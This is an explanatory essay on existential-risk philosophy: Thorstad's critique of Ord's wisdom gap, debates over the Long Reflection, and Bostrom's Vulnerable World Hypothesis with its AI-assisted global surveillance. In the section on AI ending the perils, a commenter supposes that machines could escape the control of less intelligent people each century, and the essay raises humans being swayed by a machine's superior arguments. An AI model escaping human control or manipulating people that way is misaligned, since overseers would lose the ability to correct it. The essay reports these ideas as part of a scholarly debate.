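Thorstad complains that the appeal to wisdom is "thin on details". Part of his complaint is about what "wisdom" means, and Sandberg's work helps with that part. Thorstad also asks why anyone should expect a dramatic increase in wisdom, and how that increase would end the perils quickly and leave very little risk. He addresses both questions by considering particular ways humanity might become wiser.

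Thorstad starts with a suggestion from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise during this century, as prejudices recede, insights accumulate, and people get used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks. Thorstad thinks this hope may be reasonable, but he considers these trends moderate and familiar, and much too weak to reduce existential risk by a large factor. He also notes that Bostrom attributes the thought to an optimist and does not claim that greater sanity would be enough.

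Thorstad is probably right about this, although he relies on a judgement of size rather than a calculation. A modest gain in understanding can sometimes remove most of a particular danger. After chemists worked out what CFCs do to the ozone layer, governments began to phase them out within about fifteen years, without first becoming saner in general. But CFCs were only one hazard, and substitutes were available. The time of perils ends only if people deal about as well with nearly every serious hazard, including those nobody has invented yet.

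**Unity.** A united humanity would act for everyone, while a nation acts mainly for its own citizens and their descendants. But Thorstad writes that many nations already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, and at least two contain more than 15 per cent. If a nation with 5 per cent began to care equally about everybody, it would care about twenty times as many people. So unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, which Thorstad considers orders of magnitude too little.

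The ceiling of twenty is too low for every country except India and China, the only two with more than 5 per cent of the world's people. For the United States, with about 4 per cent, the factor would be around 25, and for Russia, with less than 2 per cent, it would be more than 50. Thorstad also infers how much of a problem people would solve from how important it is, but the two need not increase together. If governments cared twenty times as much about engineered pandemics, they might reduce the danger by a factor of two or a thousand, depending on what measures were available.

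The larger omission is that unity would remove some dangers directly, however many people a government cares about. States build weapons and rush risky technologies into use partly because they fear each other. The submarine B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo because two blocs were rivals, and in a united world there would have been no enemy to use it against. Unity would also help with a problem that Thorstad raises when he discusses economic growth. Safety benefits every country, so each would prefer to leave the cost to the others, and the world spends too little on it. A single decision-maker could not pass the cost to anyone else.

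Even so, unity would have to reduce risk enormously. Suppose rivalry between states causes nine-tenths of existential risk and unity eliminates that share. Risk would then fall from 20 to 2 per cent per century, and the action in Thorstad's table, with two perilous centuries, would be worth only about 0.8 of a century. The remaining risk would come from accidents, small groups of terrorists, and mistakes that everyone makes together. A world government could also become an inescapable dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. So Thorstad underestimates what unity could do, but his conclusion that it would not end the perils by itself seems right.

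**Patience.** Governments often neglect the future because politicians need results before the next election and people not yet born have no vote. Thorstad accepts that institutions can correct some of this, such as citizens' assemblies that represent future generations and commissioners who protect their interests. But he thinks the pessimist needs much more, namely a way for largely impatient people to become willing to make great sacrifices for the far future. Voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they are.

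This overstates how much patience is needed at the start. If Ord is right about the present danger, people alive today have a strong selfish reason to reduce it. Patience becomes important later, because once the risk was down to 0.1 per cent per century, it would be well below an ordinary person's lifetime risk of dying on the road, and reducing it further would mostly benefit people in the distant future. Self-interest could therefore stop motivating further reductions well before the risk reached the level in the bottom row of the table.

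Voters sometimes accept institutions that take a longer view than they do. Many countries have independent central banks, partly so that politicians cannot stimulate the economy before an election and cause inflation after it. This is some evidence against Thorstad's prediction, but central banks require fairly small sacrifices, and most of the benefits arrive within years.

Thorstad discusses only two of Ord's nine virtues in any detail, and he allows that several together might be enough. A twentyfold reduction takes the risk from 20 to 1 per cent, which is still too high. A second, independent twentyfold reduction would take it to 0.05 per cent, and the action in the table would be worth about 32 centuries. But the virtues' effects may overlap, since a more patient civilization might be safer for largely the same reasons as a more united one. Thorstad says nobody has argued in detail that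 the combination would work.

### Other ways out of the perils

Risk might also fall for reasons that have little to do with wisdom. Thorstad considers two, and thinks the stronger is the economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. The other is space settlement. Sagan thought that every surviving civilization must become spacefaring to stay alive, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the idea at length. Settling a second planet would help against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but pessimists worry far more about dangers that people create. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take control of all life on Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that scientists who could infect everyone on Earth would be unable to get the pathogen to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would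 be better protected, but humanity will not have them for many millennia.

In a footnote, Thorstad says that he will not address the argument that artificial intelligence may end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He explains that the answer depends on questions about AI that are hard to settle in one paper.

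This footnote drew the sharpest replies. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) condensed the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, and readers argued about it in the comments. One of them, Larks, thought that most people believe in the time of perils mainly because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and that setting AGI aside therefore meant attacking a straw man. Thorstad had written that the most helpful response would be to ask Ord for more details, and Larks asked why he had not done so, since the two seemed to work in the same office.

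Another commenter, titotal, answered that a paper should be about one thing and that Thorstad had covered the most popular arguments in the academic literature. titotal credited the paper with showing that the astronomical importance of reducing risk depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which many people had not realised. Larks replied that the paper goes further, because several of its conclusions, such as the claim that pessimism hinders the case for reducing risk, hold only if the hypothesis is false or at least very doubtful. titotal eventually agreed that AI deserved more than a footnote.

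Larks's objection succeeds against the paper's general conclusion. Someone who expects AI to end the perils can accept that the arguments from wisdom, growth and space are weak without giving up that view. But the footnote does not weaken Thorstad's separate case against Ord's appeal to wisdom.

The commenters also disagreed about what AI would achieve. Jeremy Gillen wrote that AGI with the right aims should permanently reduce other existential risks. The commenter titotal said it seemed like wishful thinking to expect AGI to bring all of them almost to zero forever. If AGI cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent per century forever, titotal calculated, the value of the future would rise only from four centuries to nine. This doesn't refute Gillen's claim, because he had a much deeper cut in mind. At a permanent risk of 0.01 per cent per century, the future would be worth 9,999 centuries. But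 the calculation does show that a merely helpful AI would not be enough. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer, added that AI might itself be a recurring danger, because in every century the machines could escape the control of people less intelligent than they are.

Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned whether risk could stay high. At some point a civilization will reach what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. It could then build defences against every known threat, and no new invention would surprise it. For the risk to stay at 10 per cent per century, some threat would need to have no defence, or only a defence so expensive that nobody would pay for it. Wei Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 per cent.

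This is a serious reply to Thorstad's point that more powerful technology will bring more risk, because it gives a reason why new dangers might eventually stop appearing, though it leaves open when. If maturity is two centuries away, it could produce the high values in the table, but if it is fifty centuries away, humanity will almost certainly not survive to reach it at a risk of 20 per cent per century. The reply also assumes that a mature civilization would use its abilities to build the defences and not to attack, which again requires something like the unity and self-discipline on Ord's list.

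The AI route raises a similar difficulty for the wisdom gap argument. If a machine kept humanity safe, existential risk could fall to almost nothing without people becoming any wiser. But people would still have needed a good deal of wisdom earlier, to build the machine safely and agree on what it should do, during the period when Ord says they lack it.

### A doubtful cure and an open diagnosis

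Thorstad's objection is to the claim that greater wisdom would close the gap. He argues that unity would not lower the risk enough even if humanity achieved it, and that enough patience might, but humanity is unlikely to acquire it. Ord could answer the point about unity by better describing what a united world would do, but to answer the point about patience he would need evidence about how institutions and electorates change.

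Neither point shows that humanity is already wise enough for its technology, because Thorstad assumes a high level of present risk for the sake of argument, to "meet the pessimist on her own turf". If technology has outrun wisdom and wisdom is unlikely to catch up, humanity's position is worse than Ord thinks.

Doubts about whether humanity will become wise enough matter for policy, because proponents usually present restraint as necessary only until it does. If it never does, people would have to control dangerous technologies indefinitely, and Sagan's worry about the abuse of such controls would become much more serious.

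## The Long Reflection: a pause to work out what is valuable

In *The Precipice*, Ord sets out a three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). It then enters the Long Reflection, during which people work out what the best kind of future would be. It waits until after this reflection to take the large, irreversible steps that would bring that future about.

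The proposal calls for a different kind of wisdom from the virtues on Ord's list. Prudence, patience and unity would keep humanity alive, and people would use the Long Reflection to work out what to do with the time they had gained.

### What the proposal allows and forbids

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, promoted the idea before Ord's book appeared. In a 2018 interview he imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years on the question of what is valuable, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries on the question, and longer before any decision to settle other galaxies.

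Both are worried about moral mistakes. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill infers that people today probably make errors just as bad. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by a writer at the research organisation Forethought, applies this to space. If people had reached other stars a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and people leaving today might take factory farming. If their ships went far enough, people who later changed their minds could not call them back, because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light.

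Waiting would sacrifice little by comparison. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same share as seven hours out of an eighty-year life. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai's post offering an alternative to the Long Reflection, Ord says humanity has at most millions of years before it starts to lose an appreciable part of the future by delaying.

But a long wait is safe only if existential risk is already very low. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years. At 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving a reflection of 500 years even at the higher risk.

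Ord would postpone actions that could lock in much of humanity's future course. In *The Precipice* his examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt many different new biological forms. In his comments on Dai's post he names superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, and the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People could still do anything minor, or anything they were already confident was good. Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue, and compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. People would need enough confidence in their broad aim before each irreversible step, but they would not have to finish moral philosophy first.

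### A pause that might need a world government

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubted that humanity could reach or sustain the Long Reflection. Eliminating existential risk would probably require momentous, irreversible decisions, the kind the reflection is meant to precede. Some people would have to give up things they wanted during the reflection, and Stocker thought that only authoritarian institutions could make them do so for 10,000 years. He also doubted that there is a single best future to discover, and asked why a society that could philosophise together for that long would ever want to stop.

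The economist Robin Hanson took up Stocker's criticism in 2021 and added an argument about ordinary change:

1. People make many small, local choices, and large numbers of these choices push in the same direction.
2. Within a few decades they add up to changes so broad that reversing them would cost an enormous amount, even where it is possible in principle.
3. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional disasters, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike. It would take a world government.
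4. People living under that government would get used to a static world and many would come to think it ideal.
5. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change, and the pause might last forever.

The spread of the car illustrates Hanson's point. Nobody decided to rebuild American cities around it. Millions of people bought cars, developers built suburbs for drivers, and shops followed the customers. Undoing the result would now be hugely expensive.

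Ord replies that Hanson attacks a straw man. He writes that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over, and that they meant to restrain only radical technologies and choices. In *The Precipice* he also argued against turning the world into one country, because a single point of control could bring global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He preferred the fewest binding international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

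This answers much of Hanson's objection, since people could go on rebuilding their cities under Ord's version. Biological change is harder to fit in. Parents might each choose a small genetic improvement for a child, and after several generations humanity could be very different. Similarly, one reader of Hanson's argument thought it unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding, for thousands of years, any treatment that let people live past 120. In such cases ordinary choices add up to radical change, and stopping it would mean interfering with what many people want for themselves and their families.

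Even a ban limited to interstellar settlement would need strong enforcement everywhere, because a single launch of self-copying machines might be enough to claim distant star systems permanently. Ord says he wants no formal structure for the reflection itself, but someone would still need the power to prevent launches.

Hanson's worry about a pause without end also still partly holds. Ord suggests that choices that would close off many others, such as deliberate extinction, could require a large supermajority, as changes to constitutions often do. If ending the reflection counted as such a choice, a minority could prolong it. A fixed end date would prevent this, but nobody can say in advance how long the thinking will take.

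Some readers attribute Hanson's hostility to unusual values. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of human minds copied into computers, and one commenter said this world would contain very little of what people value. Hanson answered that it contains a great deal he values, probably more than today's world, and he ranked it above a reflection that never ended. Someone who dreads that future has more reason to accept a stifling pause. But even if Hanson's values are mistaken, he could still be right about how much control a pause would require.

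### Whether people would think well during a pause

In 2022 Larks argued that a long pause could make people worse at finding the truth. Hunters who badly misunderstand their surroundings go hungry, and armies and companies with false beliefs tend to lose to better-informed rivals. But ideas also spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, or help a group demand resources and shame its critics. Larks expected these influences to take over during a pause, when there would be no war, growth or settlement to penalise error. Larks gave universities as the main example, arguing that political fashions had taken hold there more firmly than in business, where mistakes cost money.

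Larks also feared that a society without growth would become a struggle over fixed resources. People would start from the conclusion that they deserved a larger share, then look for moral arguments to support it.

As a check on such errors, MacAskill recommended fairly free migration in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), because people's decisions to move are some evidence about which societies are better. But he also wanted to keep any one culture from dominating the rest, and thought this might require international rules against a country becoming too populous. Larks pointed out that the two ideas conflict. If the United States reached the limit, it would have to shut out newcomers, and migration would no longer be evidence of how attractive it was.

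Larks presented this as a test of what could go wrong and conceded that MacAskill had not clearly prohibited growth. The argument is much weaker against Ord's version, in which most progress continues. Competition is also an unreliable guide to morality, since slave-owning societies won wars and made profits for thousands of years. Larks replied that practical work still trains people to follow evidence and accept criticism, habits they can then use in moral philosophy. That is a good reason to keep laboratories and markets open during a reflection, but it doesn't justify hurrying to other stars.

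A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argued that any step in a long chain of reasoning may be mistaken, so people need to check their conclusions by trying things in the world. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a conclusion that depends on twenty independent steps has only about a 36 per cent chance. The commenter, like Larks, concluded that people should reflect while they expand. But people could test many moral ideas on Earth by letting communities live in different ways and seeing how they fare, whereas the only way to test settling a galaxy is to do it, which they might regret.

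### Whether safety can come first

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study global catastrophic risk, object to the order of Ord's phases. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's long-term potential, so people have to know what that potential is before they can list the threats to it. Yet Ord leaves that question to the Long Reflection, which begins only after humanity has dealt with the threats. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) conclude that people could not tell whether they had reached existential security.

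They concede that the objection hardly applies to extinction, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Nearly everyone would also want to avoid a nuclear winter, but people disagree about other cases. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp reply that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality need not see it that way. On Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new technology would also be a catastrophe, because humanity would have failed to develop as far as it could.

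Ord can reply that by "potential" he means the whole range of futures open to humanity. People could then try to keep as many of them open as possible without ranking them. But he also wants to rule out inescapable dystopias, and that requires some view of which futures are dystopian. Protecting one future can also rule out another. Someone who fears losing control of machines might see a permanent ban on superintelligence as safety, while someone who hopes to overcome human biology might see it as a disaster.

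The objection therefore leaves a smaller version of Ord's first phase intact. Humanity could reduce the risk of extinction now, with broad agreement, while still arguing about everything else. But it could not reach full existential security without settling some questions that Ord wants to postpone. Cremer and Kemp also object that the idea is elitist, and ask who the "we" doing the steering would be.

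Dai doubts the order for another reason. He thinks humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, and that lack of time to think is not their main problem. People are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without noticing it, they care a great deal about status, and they fall for plausible arguments. He calls the slow repair of these faults the Long Self-Correction. He argues that humanity cannot be secure until this repair is largely complete, because people might talk themselves into a terrible conclusion or end the process early out of overconfidence. Either mistake could itself be an existential catastrophe.

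Ord accepts most of Dai's diagnosis and treats the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He still thinks humanity should deal with the present dangers before it reflects, although he grants that removing every trap first and reflecting second is a simplification. He expects the remaining traps to work slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is optimistic because people have made moral progress over about three thousand years without a formal plan, often in very hard conditions.

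The history of slavery gives this hope mixed support. Slavery had largely disappeared from north-western Europe by the late Middle Ages, but Europeans then built a vast system of it in the Americas. Their descendants corrected this error by abolishing slavery, but only after more than three centuries, and nobody in that time had the technology to make it permanent.

### Neutral reason and the human good

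Ord and MacAskill want a reflection that people with very different values could join. In 2018 MacAskill said society should avoid committing to one moral method at the start and aim for things that look good on almost any view, such as more knowledge, more empathy and better cooperation. An argument by the philosopher R. J. Snell suggests this may not be enough.

Snell's *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024) criticizes Brendan McCord and is not about the Long Reflection. McCord, a technology entrepreneur who founded the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit in Austin, Texas, wants technologists to study philosophy and find a path between pessimism about AI and the urge to accelerate it. He describes reason as an umpire among competing views. Snell answers that an umpire has to know the purpose of the game, and that someone who understood only the physics of a moving ball could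 not referee a match.

Snell calls the umpire's kind of reason thin. It can find the best means to a goal and expose contradictions, but it cannot determine which goals are worth having. For that, Snell thinks, people need a thick account of the human good, with definite claims about what human beings are and what it means for them to flourish. They get such accounts from traditions that have argued over them for generations. Reading the great books without a tradition will not help much, because the books disagree and the reader has no way to weigh them. Snell recommends the tradition that descends from Aristotle.

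If this is right, a reflection could last 10,000 years and leave its participants cleverer but no wiser. The risk is greatest if the reflection asks people to set their convictions aside. But Ord describes moral improvement as a messy process that runs through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and he wants that process to continue. Participants would therefore bring their thick accounts to the reflection.

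Snell also admits that the Aristotelian tradition will not persuade everyone. Its followers would have to live for centuries beside people who reject it, and would need rules that both sides could accept. A thin procedure can provide those rules even if it cannot provide wisdom. Snell's argument does weaken the expectation that the traditions would eventually converge. MacAskill has allowed for the possibility that they would not, and suggested that different parts of civilisation might pursue different values as a compromise.

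### Shorter versions with help from AI

MacAskill has since moved to the more general idea of a "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) presents the Long Reflection as only one form such a society could take. A viatopia would have very little catastrophic risk, keep many options open and help better arguments win over time. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill again warned against locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future.

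The newsletter edition of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of a future worth nothing would just qualify. MacAskill adds that it would be unwise to assume a viatopia has to last long, since superintelligence could do a vast amount of thinking in a short time.

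*For A Deep Reflection* makes the same case at greater length. AI might achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand, so even a short pause could allow deep reflection. This would avoid most of the difficulties Hanson raises, because a ten-year pause would not require a static society or a government that lasts for centuries.

But it would also mean building superintelligence first, which is one of the steps Ord wants to delay. He says he always imagined the reflection coming before superintelligence, and he thinks MacAskill did too. That fits poorly with MacAskill's 2018 interviews, in which he described a world with vastly more intelligence than today's and AI systems that offer moral arguments for humans to judge. Dai's list of flaws is a serious problem for that arrangement, because if people are easily taken in by plausible philosophy, they are badly placed to judge arguments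 from a machine that argues much better than they do.

### What the wisdom gap implies about reflection

Someone can accept that technology has outrun wisdom without endorsing the Long Reflection. The existential-risk version of the argument is that people handle dangerous power badly. A society could learn to handle it well, by keeping weapons under control and testing new technologies carefully, and still have no idea what the best future would be. It could then do its moral thinking while it grew and settled new places, as Larks prefers.

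Conversely, a person might think that humanity is quite good at avoiding disasters and still want a long reflection, because past generations were so often wrong about morality.

Someone who believes in the wisdom gap does have reason to accept a weaker proposal. If people's understanding is improving and a choice cannot be undone, it is worth giving something up to make the choice later. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. Ord asks for much more, and the wisdom gap counts against his proposal, because a society that could restrain itself everywhere for centuries would already have most of the patience and unity that he says humanity lacks.

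## The Vulnerable World Hypothesis: global surveillance and who decides

One can describe the gap between power and control without mentioning wisdom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what policing, international institutions and human motives would have to be like for civilization to survive whatever it might invent. His question defines the gap much more precisely than Sagan or Ord do. It also leads him to consider surveillance of everyone on Earth, and his critics ask who would run it.

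### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful or wise policy. If it does, it can't put the ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

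Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", changes one fact in the history of physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one.

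Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. Even if the United States had closed its physics departments, the dismissed researchers would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the answer themselves. Once explosions had destroyed a few cities, governments might have banned glass, raided homes and executed people for owning the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

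Szilard acts about as wisely as anyone could in this story, and it hardly helps.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

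- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it almost impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what the group is doing.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
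- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or comfort. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Global governance resembles the coordination on Ord's list, but the other two parts have little to do with what people usually mean by wisdom, since a country could have excellent policing even if its citizens were foolish.

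Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many disasters of this size, so they would not be existential catastrophes. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophes, but he sets it aside because he thinks lesser disasters could also justify drastic measures.

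Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how they would lead to disaster:

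- **Easy nukes (Type 1).** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.
- **Safe first strike (Type 2a).** Powerful states gain a strong incentive to attack. If submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, either superpower might have been able to destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, and each would have been afraid to wait.
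- **Worse global warming (Type 2b).** Huge numbers of people each do a little damage for their own benefit, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.
- **Surprising strangelets (Type 0).** A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning, well-coordinated people set it off by accident. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

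The hidden danger is closest to Sagan's worry about CFCs. Bostrom illustrates it with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists expected a 6-megaton explosion and got 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Better foresight would help prevent errors like this, but it would do much less to prevent a first strike, because both sides might understand the danger perfectly and still attack.

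### Why better people would not be enough

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. People could restrict technology, change the range of human motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern the whole world effectively.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic. He also thinks it would be an existential catastrophe, because he defines the term to include permanent stagnation. He favours slowing particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers and support better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This gains time, but it is not a lasting solution if attack remains easier than defence.

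Changing people's motives is the closest of the four to making humanity wiser, but Bostrom expects little from it. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and a new technology might require anywhere from one to 1,000 of them to cause devastation, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing their number to 500 would prevent disaster only if the technology required more than 500 people, which would be true in about 10 per cent of cases.

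Greater altruism has a similar limit. An action might save each person who takes it some fraction of their income but ruin civilization if half the world takes it. If people will forgo savings of up to 1 per cent of their income, then doubling their altruism, so that they forgo up to 2 per cent, averts disaster only when the saving is between 1 and 2 per cent.

Bostrom is more hopeful about dangers that involve only a few states. Two nuclear powers that trusted each other as much as Finland and Sweden do would have much less reason to strike first. So Thorstad's doubts about wisdom as a cure apply most strongly to dangers that a handful of individuals could cause, because those individuals could remain dangerous even if nearly everyone else became wiser.

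### The High-tech Panopticon

The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or dispatch a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

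Every state would have to take part. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that even an otherwise well-governed state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball might not work either, since the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests designing the system so that it can operate only with permission from several independent parties.

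Bostrom also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that people might stop saying anything unconventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He offers "no judgment" on whether the arguments for such systems outweigh those against them. He claims only that the hypothesis gives one reason in their favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He suggests starting with modest measures, such as background checks on staff in certain laboratories and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies.

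### Who "we" are

Cremer and Kemp, in the 2021 version of *Democratising Risk*, treat Bostrom's paper as a warning about the whole field of existential risk. They think a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines transhumanism, which values moving beyond human biology; total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, which puts effects on the distant future first in at least some situations.

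Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. These figures make it likely that the combination is rare, but they don't measure what the world's population thinks, and Cremer and Kemp call for more surveys. They say that an unrepresentative view may still be true, but that relying on a single unusual view is dangerous when so much is uncertain.

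They also call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Nearly every court and central bank fits this definition, so being an elite cannot be a serious fault on its own. The group's powers and who can remove it matter more.

Cremer and Kemp answer that existential risk researchers are gaining influence quickly, even though researchers do not usually make policy. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks, Boris Johnson cited Ord while British prime minister, and a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government. The field's money comes largely from a few very rich people. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz,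 had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Such funding may affect which questions researchers ask and which remedies they propose, but it does not affect how deadly a pathogen would be.

Cremer and Kemp asked Ord who the "we" steering humanity would be, and the question is more pressing when the remedy is to watch everyone. Bostrom only partly answers it. He says his argument supports the power to suppress what a very large supermajority strongly opposes, not a general power to make people conform. This describes what the system must be able to stop, but not who would control it. He also writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A foreign government would then be deciding for most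 of humanity.

### The misuse of extreme remedies

Cremer and Kemp expect governments to abuse emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act's provisions came to support a vast surveillance network. Fear of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. That finding is weaker evidence, because a badly run government might both rely on emergency powers and lose more lives.

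They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the organisations most likely to create dangerous technologies are often the ones that control the surveillance. Bostrom partly agrees. He writes that stronger control over citizens may have made wars between states worse in the past, because it helped governments tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

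Cremer and Kemp go too far when they call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", because he declines to say whether it would be desirable overall. They defend their reading by pointing out that he published the paper in a policy journal, included a list of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. These facts do support their worry about misuse, because a politician could easily quote the list and leave out the qualifications.

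Some critics of global surveillance would rather stop some dangerous technologies than build them and watch everyone. They cite as a precedent a 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification, which followed an attempt by the United States to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The convention seems to have curtailed research. Governments agreed to it without a world state, but they were giving up a weapon of doubtful value. It would be much harder to get them to give up a weapon they expected to win a war.

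### Citizens, experts and voters

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate about the future, surveys to find out what people want, and the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, so that decisions aren't left to a small group of experts. They say policies to reduce existential risk should pass through deliberative assemblies and then be approved by a wider group of ordinary citizens.

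They think this would produce better decisions as well as fairer ones. They rely partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. But the problem-solvers in that model all agree on what counts as a better solution. The model is therefore more relevant to predicting a pandemic than to deciding how much freedom to give up to prevent one.

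Cremer and Kemp also expect democracy to block extreme measures, because voters would bear the consequences. They note that democracies prevent famines and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. But in a thought experiment where a few great cities have been destroyed, Bostrom expects strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If he is right, frightened voters might demand the extreme measures that Cremer and Kemp expect them to reject.

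Readers of *Democratising Risk* discussed the question on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Technocracy vs populism*, freedomandutility (2021) described it as a choice between following expert opinion and following public opinion. Public opinion brings in more moral views, which is useful when nobody is sure what is right. Selfish experts are also more dangerous than a selfish majority, whose policies at least benefit more people. But experts are more likely to be correct, which matters most when some options are far better than others. Existential risk involves both extreme uncertainty, which favours following the public, and extreme differences between options, which favour following experts. freedomandutility suggested that experts might try to persuade the public instead of lobbying officials.

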